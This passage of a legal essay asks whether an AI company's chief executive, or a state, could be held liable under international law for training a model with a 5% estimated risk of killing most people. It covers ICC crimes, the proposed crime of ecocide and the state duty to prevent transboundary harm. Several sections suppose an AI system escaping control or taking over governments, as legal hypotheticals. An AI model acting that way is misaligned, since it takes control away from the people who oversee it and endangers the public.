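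Even if the ICC adopted both rulings, they would not be enough to convict the chief executive. Galić was fighting a war, and the tribunal's relaxed standard concerned whom his guns would hit. Tadić had joined a plan that was itself criminal, to drive non-Serbs from their homes. Training an AI model is lawful, so there is no criminal plan that could make the chief executive liable for additional crimes.

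The ICC is also not free to borrow the standard, because Article 21 of the Rome Statute requires its judges to apply the Statute first and other international law only second. The Statute's crime of attacking civilians uses the word "intentionally", where the 1977 protocol used "wilfully".

### Responsibility for other people's crimes

The Statute does relax its standard of fault for some people who help with a crime or fail to stop one.

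| Rule | Required state of mind | Who commits the main crime |
|---|---|---|
| Military commanders (Article 28) | Knew or should have known of the crimes | Forces under their control |
| Civilian superiors (Article 28) | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes | Subordinates under their control |
| Aiding (Article 25(3)(c)) | Acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime | Another person |
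| Contributing to a group crime (Article 25(3)(d)) | Aimed to further the group's criminal purpose, or knew that it intended the crime | A group with a common purpose |

The rule on civilian superiors, who include chief executives, sets a standard close to recklessness. But the information that the executive ignores must show that subordinates "were committing or about to commit" one of the court's crimes, and engineers who train a model are not doing that. The model may later kill people, but it isn't a person, so it cannot commit a crime or, on the usual view, be anyone's subordinate.

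Scharf and Bazzy want courts to depart from the usual view by treating military AI systems as "digital subordinates" and extending the idea of a commander to everyone who shapes what those systems do, including developers and procurement officers. These people would be liable if they should have known that the system would produce unlawful attacks. The proposal's appeal is that nobody could escape liability by blaming the machine or staying ignorant of its flaws. Scharf and Bazzy think judges could do this without a new treaty, which they consider unlikely in the current political climate. They also mention specialists' fear that reopening the law of war would give governments a chance to weaken it.

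But they also accept that AI has no intent of its own, which undermines the analogy. Command responsibility makes one person answer for another person's crime, so if the subordinate cannot commit a crime, the commander has nothing to answer for. Coco makes this objection and adds that controlling a weapon is different in kind from controlling people. The "should have known" standard also applies only to military commanders and those who effectively act as such. A software executive would normally fall under the rule for civilians, which is harder for prosecutors to meet.

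Loss of control would create another problem, because a superior must have effective control over subordinates to be liable for their crimes, and nobody controls a system that has escaped.

A charge of aiding a crime has a different weakness, because the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Coco notes that customary international law may require only knowledge. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to the SS and he knew they were using it to kill people. *Of Code and Consequence* mentions the case when discussing industrialists who were held personally responsible for what their companies did. A modern equivalent might be a firm whose software selects targets for an army that commits war crimes. *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, considers whether suppliers of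 such systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. Like Tesch, they would be helping a customer who kills on purpose.

Knowledge is enough to convict someone of contributing to a group crime. On this basis, the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, in 2014 for providing weapons and other support for an attack on the village of Bogoro. Scharf and Bazzy see the judgment as a model for AI cases because it rested on a knowing contribution to violence with foreseeable results. They would treat the AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and its developers and users as accessories. They also argue that dolus eventualis fits these developers and users better than direct intent does, and cite scholarship arguing that Article 30 allows it.

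The Bemba and Lubanga rulings make that last step very difficult. The comparison with Katanga is also limited, because the Statute requires knowledge of "the intention of the group to commit the crime". Katanga was helping fighters who meant to attack civilians, and nobody at the hypothetical company has that intention.

### Crimes committed with AI

All this scholarship starts with somebody using AI to commit a crime. Coco works through four hypothetical scenarios. A cyber specialist corrupts an enemy's targeting data so that the enemy bombs hospitals. A general deploys an autonomous weapon that has already mistaken civilians for fighters. An engineer builds an algorithm to spread hatred of a minority, and an intelligence officer's profiling tool leads to mass detentions.

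The general has most in common with the chief executive, since both know of a danger and proceed. Coco thinks the general could be guilty under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, though the ICC's default rule is stricter. Unlike the executive, who is running a company, the general is already using force in a war.

Scharf and Bazzy's main example is Lavender, a system that recommended people as targets to the Israeli military in Gaza. It reportedly came into wide use once it was right 90% of the time, and analysts often spent only 20 seconds on each recommendation. Lavender's 10% error rate differs from the executive's 5% risk because Lavender made many recommendations. If its errors were independent, anyone who approved 44 of them had a 99% chance of approving at least one mistake (1 − 0.9⁴⁴). Not every mistake is a war crime, but a prosecutor could plausibly argue that mistakes were virtually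 certain. The chief executive would have to take the same 5% risk about 90 times to reach that level, and presumably couldn't continue after the first catastrophe.

Coco discusses what happens when an AI system acts autonomously and no human has a guilty state of mind. Some scholars call this a "hard AI crime", but it isn't a crime under current law, so nobody can be guilty of aiding it. A disaster caused by loss of control would probably be such a case. Coco suggests that states consider lowering the required standard of fault, which would change existing law.

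### The prosecutor's environmental policy

Environmental lawyers have faced a similar problem for longer, because pollution also kills people without anyone intending it. On 4 December 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office launched a policy on how it would use the existing crimes to prosecute people who damage the environment. Sarliève and Martini (2026), in *From Policy to Practice*, call the policy groundbreaking and write that severe environmental harm "can now be prosecuted as an international crime".

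The International Criminal Court's *Policy on Addressing Environmental Damage through the Rome Statute* (2025) applies to crimes already in the Statute when offenders commit them by means of serious environmental damage or cause such damage in the process. The policy did not create a new crime, since a prosecutor has no power to do so. Stop Ecocide's *Historic ICC Policy Puts Ecological Harm at the Centre* also describes the policy as a framework for dealing with damage "within existing ICC crimes", and the group continues to campaign for a separate crime of ecocide.

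The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* reports that, according to the policy, pollution that displaces, injures or kills people may fall under the Statute's existing crimes. For example, a militia that poisoned a community's wells to drive people off their land could be guilty of forcible transfer, a crime against humanity.

The policy would do much less against a mining company that poisoned the same wells through carelessness. A December 2024 draft required a causal link between the harm and the offender's "intentional actions". It also stated that such crimes could occur in peacetime as well as in war. A working group of the ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise before the court, found this hard to reconcile with the definition of crimes against humanity. Peacetime is not an obstacle, because Article 7 does not require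 an armed conflict. But Article 7 does require an attack, and neither careless mining nor careless programming is one.

An AI catastrophe would be easier to prosecute than some environmental destruction in one respect, because it would have many human victims. *The OTP's New Policy on Environmental Crimes* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the draft policy's description of the Rome Statute as "largely anthropocentric", meaning that it mostly protects human beings. Prosecutors therefore struggle with cases such as the destruction of an uninhabited forest. But the AI case lacks both an attack and intent, and the environmental policy contains no substitute for either.

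The prosecutor's office has a second policy, on cyber-enabled crimes, but it also covers only existing offences, in this case those that people commit or assist by digital means. The Filipino Times' *ICC launches new policy to prosecute cyber-enabled international crimes* reports that the office has promised to pursue both those who commit such crimes and those who facilitate them. The policy could help against a government that used AI to organise a genocide, but a company that merely trains a risky model is not facilitating an existing crime.

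### Why judges cannot stretch the definitions

Article 22 bans extending crimes by analogy, so a judge cannot read "attack" as including any grave danger that an organisation knowingly creates, even if the judge thinks the executive's conduct monstrous. The reason for the ban is fairness, since an executive could read the whole of Article 7 before a training run and find no warning that the run might be a crime against humanity.

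Scharf and Bazzy might answer that Article 22 restricts only the "definition of a crime", while they want to adapt the rules on who counts as taking part in one. The distinction is reasonable, but in 2012 Christine Van den Wyngaert, then an ICC judge, argued that strict construction also applies to the rules on participation, because the drafters wanted to avoid the judicial creativity of earlier tribunals. Even a court that read those rules broadly would still have to identify a crime that the developer took part in.

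States could amend the Statute, but a new crime would not apply to models that companies had already trained.

The court can try only natural persons, so the prosecutor would also have to find every element of guilt in one person. The 1998 negotiators considered giving the court power over companies but dropped the idea. In a large AI company, one person may write the alarming memo, another may see the failed safety test, and a third may approve the budget. Coco calls this the "problem of many hands". In the invented case, the same person makes the estimate and the decision, but in real companies different people may do so.

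### The two variants

In variant A nobody dies, so the only possible charge is attempt. Under Article 25(3)(f), the accused must have taken a substantial step towards committing a crime that then did not occur "because of circumstances independent of the person's intentions", as when an assassin's gun jams. The chief executive hoped the AI system would be harmless, so if it is, nothing has thwarted the chief executive's intentions. The 200 million expected deaths make no difference, because the Statute does not punish people for expected deaths.

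In variant B, the prosecutor could prove the deaths and might be able to prove that the training run caused them. The charge of murder as a crime against humanity would still fail on two separate grounds. The executive did not regard the deaths as virtually certain, and the company had no policy of attacking civilians. A frank internal email about the danger would not help the prosecutor much unless its author wrote that people were going to die.

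The facts would have to be considerably worse. Suppose the system kills a hundred people in its first week, and engineers tell the executive it will go on killing. The executive keeps it running because a shutdown would let a rival take the lead. The executive now knows that more people will die in the ordinary course of events, which is what Article 30 requires. A prosecutor could also argue that the company had adopted a policy of continuing to kill civilians for profit. The defence would probably win by answering that the aim was still commercial and the victims still incidental, but the argument would be close.

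This case depends on the executive still being able to switch the system off. If the system had escaped control, the prosecutor would have to rely on the original decision to train it, made when catastrophe seemed 5% likely.

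## Would an international crime of ecocide cover it?

Environmental campaigners want to add ecocide as the ICC's fifth crime. Their draft would remove both obstacles that defeat a murder charge against the chief executive, because it requires neither an attack on civilians nor near-certainty that harm will follow. The draft is not in force, and it was written to address harms such as poisoned rivers and burning forests. But it is the most developed proposal for an international crime of taking risks, and anyone drafting such a crime for AI would probably start from it.

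### The campaign

American scientists coined the word "ecocide" around 1970 to condemn their government for spraying Agent Orange and other herbicides on the forests of Vietnam. In 1972 the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, used it at the UN's environment conference in Stockholm and called the destruction an outrage that needed urgent international attention. Killean recounts in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?* that a UN sub-commission debated adding ecocide to the definition of genocide in the 1980s and decided against it. When states wrote the Rome Statute in 1998, they made severe damage to nature a crime only in war between states, and only if clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

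In 2010 the Scottish barrister Polly Higgins asked the UN's International Law Commission to recognise ecocide as a crime in peacetime, and she campaigned for this until her death in 2019. The Stop Ecocide Foundation, which grew out of her work, assembled a panel of twelve lawyers under Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow, which published its definition of ecocide in June 2021. On 9 September 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding the crime to the Rome Statute. The Democratic Republic of the Congo later backed them.

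Progress at the International Criminal Court has been slow since then. Vanuatu presented the text twice in 2024 to the member states' working group on amendments, but the group spent much of 2025 on the crime of aggression. At a special session in July 2025, the Assembly of States Parties, where the court's members vote, created a separate subgroup on aggression and scheduled another meeting on that crime for 2027.

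Jojo Mehta, who runs Stop Ecocide International, nevertheless told The Brussels Times that the campaign had moved "at rocket speed". Her evidence included an October 2025 vote at the congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and campaign groups. Of the 46 states that voted on a resolution endorsing the crime, more voted in favour than abstained, and only a handful, including Saudi Arabia and Norway, voted against. But the vote creates no commitments at the ICC, where an amendment needs a two-thirds majority, or more than 80 states.

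Ecocide was still a proposal when the Assembly opened its 25th session on 30 November 2026. As Jimenez Martinez (2026) explains in *Governing Under Siege*, the Assembly's bureau moved the session from New York to The Hague, partly because of American sanctions on the court's officials, and it lasts eight days rather than eleven. According to Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026), there are growing signs that members will change the Statute to satisfy President Trump. Members who are considering how to reduce the court's powers are unlikely to add a new crime soon.

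### The 2021 definition

*200 Words to Save the Planet*, by the panel's deputy co-chair, Mackintosh, gives the full text. A person commits ecocide through "unlawful or wanton acts" if they know of "a substantial likelihood" that the acts will cause environmental damage that is severe and either widespread or long-term.

| Term | Meaning in the draft |
|---|---|
| Unlawful | Against national or international law |
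| Wanton | With reckless disregard for damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits |
| Severe | Very serious harm to any element of the environment, including "grave impacts on human life" or on natural, cultural or economic resources |
| Widespread | Extending beyond a limited area, crossing a border, or affecting a whole ecosystem, a species or "a large number of human beings" |
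| Long-term | Irreversible, or too serious for nature to repair within a reasonable time |
| Environment | The earth, including its living things, ice, rock, water and air, as well as outer space |

The panel's text does not define "unlawful". The meaning in the table comes from the draft Elements of Crimes that Vanuatu added in November 2024. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) reproduces that draft with a commentary.

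Ecocide is an endangerment offence. As Mackintosh explains, the criminal act is creating a dangerous situation, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that damage occurred or that the act caused it. An executive who ordered a mining company to store toxic waste behind a dam that was likely to burst could be guilty while the dam was still standing. The lack of victims in variant A would therefore not rule out a charge.

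The draft also lowers the standard of fault. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which the court reads as requiring virtual certainty, applies "unless otherwise provided", and the ecocide article provides otherwise. In its commentary, the panel says the usual standard would let very blameworthy conduct go unpunished, because people can rarely be nearly certain of environmental harm in advance. It compares the new standard to recklessness and dolus eventualis.

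A developer who sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary would still escape liability, because the 2021 text requires actual knowledge that severe harm was likely. Stop Ecocide International's *What Is Ecocide Law?* describes the crime more broadly, as covering someone who "should have known" this. The commentary extends "reckless disregard" to people who never considered the matter, but that phrase is part of the definition of "wanton" and concerns the balance between damage and benefits. The prosecutor must separately prove that the accused knew damage was likely.

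The hypothetical executive has a different defence. Under the draft Elements, the acts must have been substantially likely to cause the damage, and the accused must have known it. The executive's memo is weak evidence of how likely the damage actually was. The prosecutor wouldn't have to prove what caused a disaster, which is a great help in climate cases, but would have to prove how likely one was, and that may be harder with AI.

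### Is 5% a "substantial likelihood"?

The draft and its commentary give no percentage for a "substantial likelihood". The Colorado judges in the skiing case thought a risk could be substantial at well below 50% if the possible harm was grave enough, and a prosecutor would want to use the same reasoning. But "risk" can cover both the probability and the severity of a harm, whereas "likelihood" normally means only probability. The ecocide definition already has a separate requirement for the severity of the damage, so it would be hard to justify counting severity again to treat a 5% likelihood as substantial.

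The panel could have used other wording. It notes in its commentary that some of the ICC's existing war crimes require only that the accused knew their conduct "could result in death or serious injury". A 5% chance would easily meet that test. Because the panel chose "substantial likelihood" instead, judges would probably infer that it means something more.

The Yugoslavia tribunal used almost the same phrase in 2004, in its appeal judgment on the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić. It held that, to be liable, someone who orders an act must be aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime will result, and that knowing of some risk, however low, is not enough. The tribunal didn't define "substantial" as a numerical probability either.

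Killean mentions an argument for a lower threshold from the legal scholar Matthew Gillett, who suggests that the precautionary principle could help courts focus on whether the accused knowingly took a risk and failed to take preventive measures. That describes the chief executive well. But the principle is meant to guide governments, and in a criminal trial it is unlikely to override the rule that ambiguity favours the accused.

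An estimate of 5% is therefore probably too low. Dario Amodei's 25% would be arguable and Marcus Williams's 70% would almost certainly be enough, if the prosecutor could show that the estimate was sound and applied to the system in question.

The prosecutor might reach a higher figure in two ways. First, the executive's 5% covers only the death of most people, and much smaller disasters can be severe and widespread. If another memo put the chance of the system wrecking a region's water supply at 40%, the prosecutor could build the case on that. Second, the draft covers "cumulative acts". Suppose the company trains a new model every year and each one carries an independent 5% risk. Over 14 models, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The prosecutor could charge the executive over the whole programme, but the executive would have to have known the combined figure. The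 executive would presumably reply that each model taught the company how to make the next one safer.

### Killing people and sparing nature

A disaster that killed billions of people but left forests and oceans unharmed might not count as environmental damage.

The argument that it would is fairly simple. The draft defines the environment to include the biosphere, the part of the planet where life exists, and human beings are part of that life. Harm to "any element" of the environment can be severe, and the draft gives "grave impacts on human life" as an example. Damage is widespread if many people suffer it. On this reading, even the 10,000 deaths in variant B could be enough.

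But this reading would make ecocide a crime of mass killing in general. Smoking kills more than seven million people a year, so tobacco executives would be committing ecocide, and so would a drug company that knowingly sold a medicine likely to poison thousands of patients. Vanuatu probably did not mean this. Its proposed preamble describes severe destruction and deterioration of the environment as a danger to human systems. The more natural reading is that deaths make environmental damage more serious but cannot replace it. If dioxin from a factory fire poisons a valley, the villagers' deaths count because the valley is poisoned. Strict construction also favours this reading.

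The prosecutor would have a good reply if the catastrophe were large enough. The world has more than 400 nuclear reactors, along with countless oil wells, dams and chemical works that need staff. If most people died within a few weeks, many of these sites would fail and contaminate the land and water around them. The defence might argue that nature as a whole could benefit from having fewer humans, as wildlife has around Chernobyl since people left. But under the definition, severe harm to any element of the environment is enough, even if other elements recover. Knowledge would be harder to prove, because the executive's memo is about people. The court would have to infer that someone who had seriously imagined the death of most people had also realised what would happen to the power stations.

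How well the crime fits AI therefore depends on how the catastrophe happens.

| Catastrophe | Damage to nature | Fit with the definition |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen that infects only humans | Little, apart from abandoned industrial sites | Poor |
| A nuclear exchange | Fallout, and soot that blocks sunlight | Good |
| An AI takeover that turns land and water over to industry | Possibly near total | Good |
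| An AI takeover that leaves people alive but powerless | Perhaps none | None |

A pathogen is the most plausible way for AI misuse to kill millions, but it is a poor candidate for ecocide. It would fit better if the disease also spread to wild animals, because the definition covers damage to an entire species. Causation is also a problem. If a terrorist used a model to design the virus, the terrorist's deliberate decision came between the training run and the outbreak, and the draft doesn't specify when such a decision relieves the developer of responsibility.

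A nuclear war comes closest to what the panel's lawyers had in mind, since soot from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and cool the planet for years. A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer knew the AI system was substantially likely to cause such a war, perhaps because a government was connecting it to early-warning systems.

Whether an AI takeover would count as ecocide depends on how much it damaged the environment. An AI system with no use for humans might cover farmland with power plants and data centres, which would be ecocide on any reading. It might instead take permanent control of governments and leave the environment largely intact. That would not be ecocide, even though many people would call the loss of all human power a catastrophe.

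All this makes the 5% problem worse. The executive probably doesn't know how the system would kill people, so the estimate covers several possibilities. If only a third of that 5% involves severe damage to nature, the legally relevant likelihood is below 2%.

### Unlawful or wanton

Even if the prosecutor gets past these difficulties, the training run must still be either unlawful or wanton. Mackintosh explains that the panel included both terms because international environmental law has few firm prohibitions, while national laws vary and may be too weak.

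The training run probably isn't unlawful. If the company failed to publish what SB 53 requires, that failure would be unlawful, but SB 53 allows the training itself. International rules on preventing harm across borders bind states, not executives. The prosecutor's best chance of showing that the run was unlawful is the law of the country where the data centre is. If that country has a general endangerment offence and the training run breaches it, the run is unlawful, and the prosecutor can ignore the clause on social and economic benefits. The executive could still argue that the risk was justified, but only under the national offence.

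Otherwise the prosecutor must prove that the run was wanton, which means comparing the damage with the benefits. The text does not settle whether to discount the damage by its probability. Without a discount, the damage is the death of at least four billion people, plus any resulting harm to the planet, and no plausible benefit could outweigh it. A judge might decline to apply a discount, because the requirement of a substantial likelihood already protects people who take remote risks, such as the operators of a well-run nuclear plant.

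If the harm is discounted by its probability, the calculation is the same as under ordinary recklessness, and the benefits must outweigh 200 million expected deaths. But the damage must be "clearly" excessive, so the defence only needs to show that the comparison is unclear. Experts disagree about whether AI will kill everyone and about whether it will cure cancer, so an honest judge might find that it is.

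The commentary contains a better argument for the prosecution. It states that the crime excludes legal, socially beneficial activities if their operators minimise the impact and do less environmental harm than the available alternatives would. A slower project with better safety tests is an available alternative with most of the same benefits. The executive would answer that a careless rival would finish first, and the court would again have to examine whether the company had been more careful than its rivals.

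### Objections and replies

In May 2026 the ICC Forum, an online debate for specialists, published six comments on whether to add ecocide to the Rome Statute. Most contributors support adding it, some with heavy qualifications, but they disagree about how to define it.

Killean, who is cautiously in favour, thinks the definition leaves too much for prosecutors and judges to work out. A ban on "severe" damage to "any element" of the environment, for instance, gives people little warning of what they may not do. She would add examples of ecocidal acts and keep a residual category for new kinds of harm. The panel replies that its terms are familiar. Mackintosh points out that "severe", "widespread" and "long-term" already appear in treaties on warfare and in the Rome Statute, and that "unlawful" and "wanton" come from the war crime of destroying property. Rosemary Mwanza, a lecturer at Kabarak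 University in Kenya, adds that the ICJ made the underlying wrong less vague in its 2025 opinion on climate change, which spelled out states' duties to prevent serious environmental harm.

Neither reply helps much with AI. Judges know how to decide whether an oil spill is severe, but they have no experience of deciding whether a training run is likely to cause one of the disasters in the table above. A list of examples might even make a prosecution harder, because it would presumably name things like deforestation and toxic dumping, and a defence lawyer would argue that the residual category covered only similar acts.

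The clause on social and economic benefits has attracted the most criticism. Many environmental lawyers object that it allows people to destroy nature if the profits are high enough. Killean would at least delete "clearly", and asks whether some damage should count as ecocide regardless of the benefits. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already prohibits widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage in war regardless of the military advantage. Christina Voigt, a member of the panel, has defended its compromise on tactical grounds, writing that a definition that considered only nature "might have been detrimental to the likelihood for being adopted".

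Darryl Robinson, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, gives a more principled defence of weighing benefits. He argues that growing food and producing energy for hundreds of millions of people may do severe damage even when everyone involved is careful, and that stopping might be worse. If the law set the threshold for damage high enough to exempt all such activities, it would apply to almost nothing. He concludes that a crime needs a test of whether the conduct was irresponsible, and suggests asking whether the conduct serves vital needs and is the least harmful option. He takes no position on whether the ICC should be able to prosecute ecocide.

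Robinson's argument is convincing for farms and power stations, but less so for frontier AI. People will starve if farming stops, but nobody yet depends on a model that hasn't been trained. An absolute rule against risking the death of most people would forbid very little that anyone needs, so Killean's idea of a harm that no benefit can excuse may suit AI better than the environmental cases she had in mind. The rule would still need to set a minimum probability of harm, since almost any powerful technology carries a tiny chance of disaster.

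Critics also doubt that the ICC is the right court. Stavros Pantazopoulos, a researcher at the University of Athens, cites Danuta Palarczyk's argument that an institution designed around human victims will struggle to protect nature for its own sake, whatever crimes its statute contains. Forests and rivers, for instance, cannot receive reparations. This objection is weaker for AI, because the main victims would be human. But if reformers responded to it by removing the references to human life from the definition, making ecocide a purely ecological crime, they would also remove the prosecutor's best argument for applying it to AI.

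Daniel Odonkor, a Ghanaian lawyer, takes the opposite approach. Some 1.1 million Ghanaians work in illegal gold mining, which has polluted most of the country's rivers and lakes. He fears that the 2021 definition would make these poor miners international criminals while their financiers stayed hidden. His alternative requires actual environmental damage, together with serious harm to people or a substantial likelihood of it. Including harm to people sounds more suitable for AI, but the executive in variant A would go free because no environmental damage has happened. A pathogen that harmed people without damaging the environment would still not count.

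Christopher Lentz, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, is more worried about the court's capacity. States have already failed to arrest or surrender 33 people wanted by the court, and the United States has sanctioned eight of the court's 18 judges. He would add a fifth crime only if member states gave the court the money and cooperation to enforce it. Governments that would not arrest a wanted head of state might be equally reluctant to arrest the head of a company their economies relied on.

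### Environmental destruction as a crime against humanity

Some environmental lawyers prefer a different treaty. In 2019 the International Law Commission sent the UN General Assembly draft articles for a convention on crimes against humanity, and states plan to negotiate the final text at conferences in 2028 and 2029. The International Union for Conservation of Nature and the American Branch of the International Law Association want the convention to list "environmental destruction" as a twelfth crime against humanity, alongside crimes such as murder and torture.

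States that joined the convention would have to prevent these crimes and prosecute them in their own courts, so it would not depend on the ICC. The convention may also have better political prospects, since Lentz reports that 59 states have said they are open to including an environmental crime. By contrast, only four governments have formally proposed or fully endorsed the ecocide amendment.

Mehta (2026), in *Criminalising Catastrophe*, praises the proposal's aims but argues that it faces practical and structural barriers because it builds on the Rome Statute. (Rohini Mehta is not the Jojo Mehta who runs the ecocide campaign.) The convention would copy the Statute's definition of crimes against humanity, including the requirement of an attack on a civilian population, so, like the existing crimes, it would not cover careless polluters or the invented AI company.

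The draft articles have no counterpart to Article 30, so national courts might apply their own, lower standards of fault. Lower standards would not help prosecute the chief executive unless the negotiators also dropped the requirement of an attack. Environmental destruction would then no longer be a crime against humanity in the usual sense, and would be much closer to ecocide.

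## Does the duty to prevent harm to other states cover AI built on a state's territory?

The chief executive would probably escape liability under both the ICC's existing crimes and the proposed crime of ecocide. A claim against the governments that let the training run go ahead would be easier in one respect, because it requires no criminal intent. Under customary international law, states have a duty to prevent transboundary harm, which requires them to take care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other states. The duty covers the activities of private companies, so a claimant would not have to show that the company's conduct was the government's own. But courts have developed the duty mostly in disputes about pollution, and governments disagree about whether it covers harm done through computers.

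### A smelter, a minefield and a pulp mill

In the 1920s a private smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia valley into Washington state, where it damaged crops and trees. The United States complained to Canada, and the two governments agreed to arbitrate. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. Canada paid $428,000 in total, and the tribunal ordered the smelter to limit its emissions by season and weather.

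The United States won that case after a foreign company harmed it, but it would be the defendant in the hypothetical one. An American lawyer could point out that Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for the damage, so the tribunal never had to decide whether the Canadian government had been careless.

Knowledge was the central issue in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain never proved who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible because it had watched the strait too closely for anyone to lay mines there without Albania knowing, and it had warned no one. The judges relied on every state's obligation not to "allow knowingly" the use of its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. They added that a state's control over its territory does not by itself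 prove that it knew what happened there. But a victim state may rely more freely on inference, because it can't investigate on another state's territory.

The court applied the duty to a large pulp mill in 2010. Uruguay had allowed a Finnish company to build the mill on a river that it shares with Argentina, and Argentina said the mill was polluting the water. The judges traced the duty back to Corfu Channel and held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The state must make rules for private operators and enforce them, and it must assess the environmental impact of a risky project before it begins. Uruguay had broken its treaty obligations to inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorising the work. But Argentina failed to prove harmful pollution, so the mill stayed open.

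The duty is therefore one of due diligence, so a state that took proper care has not broken it even if harm follows. It is less clear whether a careless state breaks it when no harm follows. In 2015 the court found that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully by building a road beside a river on the Nicaraguan border without first assessing the environmental impact, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. But under the International Law Commission's general rules on state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only if the event occurs. In variant A, a claimant would do better to complain about a missing risk assessment than about a failure to prevent a catastrophe.

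### How the climate opinion measures care

In July 2025, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, the ICJ gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on climate change. The judges unanimously held that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a government can break this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. The opinion is not binding, but the customary duty it describes binds every state, including those that have left the climate treaties.

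The court named seven things that bear on whether a state has been diligent.

| Factor | What a state should do | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate measures | Pass laws that restrain private companies, and enforce them | SB 53 requires disclosure but sets no maximum risk |
| Scientific and technological information | Actively seek the best evidence on how likely and how serious the harm is | The company holds most of the evidence |
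| International rules and standards | Take account of treaties and relevant non-binding standards | No agreed level of acceptable risk exists |
| Capabilities | Do more if it has more money and expertise | The United States has plenty of both |
| Precaution | Act without waiting for full scientific certainty | Experts disagree about the danger |
| Risk assessment | Assess the possible harm before a project starts | The company assesses its own system |
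| Notification and consultation | Inform and consult the states at risk | Nearly every state is at risk |

The more probable and serious the possible harm, the more care the duty requires. For climate change, the court called the standard "stringent". The chief executive's scenario is at least as grave, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The judges could rely on decades of reports from the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. They could also measure national policies against an agreed temperature goal. A court hearing an AI case would have expert estimates ranging from 0% to 70% and no comparable goal.

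This makes the obligation to seek information especially important. A government that has never examined a frontier model cannot easily excuse itself by saying that nobody knows how dangerous the model is, and it would at least have to explain why it didn't examine it.

### The 2001 articles on hazardous activities

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities give the most detailed account of what a careful state should do. The General Assembly has commended them to governments, but states have never turned them into a treaty. Some articles, such as the duty to assess risks, reflect customary international law, but the more detailed procedures are probably only recommendations.

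Under the articles, a hazardous activity needs the state's prior authorisation, and the state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to people, property and the environment abroad. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to suffer it and give them the technical information. It should then wait up to six months for their response before deciding. The countries must consult if any of them asks, and look for a solution that balances their interests fairly. If they can't agree, the state may still go ahead, but it must take the others' interests into account.

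The procedure suits a dam better than an AI model. The United States would have to notify more than 190 governments, and six months is a long time in an industry where companies release several models a year. The articles let a state withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, and a frontier model may involve both. They also make the affected state's own standards a factor in balancing interests, so a government that lets its own companies train similar models without a permit would have a weak complaint. A country with strict rules and no frontier developer would have a stronger one.

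In the invented case, the United States looks worst on authorisation. SB 53 doesn't require a permit, and if federal law doesn't either, the company alone decides whether to run a 5% risk of killing most people.

The articles' definition of risk fits this decision closely because it includes both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A 5% chance is probably too low to be a substantial likelihood under the proposed crime of ecocide, but a low probability is enough under the articles if the harm would be disastrous. The test is also objective, since the commission's commentary says it depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known. A minister who sincerely dismissed the danger would therefore have no defence if such an observer would have taken it seriously.

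But the articles apply only to harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences". The commission added this limit mainly to keep out disputes over economic policy, such as one over an interest rate rise that ruins a neighbour's exporters. The limit might also exclude harm from AI agents that emptied foreign bank accounts, or from an AI system that took lasting control of governments without hurting anyone. Deaths from a pathogen or a wrecked power grid would certainly count as physical harm.

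A defence lawyer could still argue that the activity itself must be physical, because the commentary says that the harm must flow from a physical quality of the activity. Its example is a weapons stockpile, where the risk of an accidental explosion is covered but the risk that somebody later uses the weapons in a war is not. On this reading, a terrorist's misuse of an AI model resembles the use of the weapons, and loss of control resembles the explosion. The comparison is imperfect because explosives are dangerous because of their chemistry, whereas software does physical damage only through the machines and people it can influence. A court that applied this limit literally would exclude most AI disasters, even those that killed millions of people.

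### A binding duty or a voluntary norm?

The Corfu Channel judgment does not limit the obligation to mines or the environment. Some governments, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, conclude that it also applies to computers, so a state that knows hackers are using servers on its territory to attack another country must take reasonable steps to stop them. On this view, a general rule covers new technology automatically, and anyone claiming an exception must prove that states have created one.

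The British, Israeli and American governments are not persuaded that international law already imposes this duty for information technology. Their best evidence is a 2015 report by a UN group of government experts, which listed among its voluntary, non-binding norms that states "should not" knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts with information technology. The argument is that states would hardly have called the rule voluntary if they thought it already bound them. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and belief in a legal obligation needed to establish a general duty of due diligence.

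The first group can answer that a voluntary norm may repeat a binding rule without replacing it, much as a company's code of conduct may tell staff not to steal. This is a good answer for harm a government already knows about, because the Corfu Channel principle was law long before negotiations about cyberspace began.

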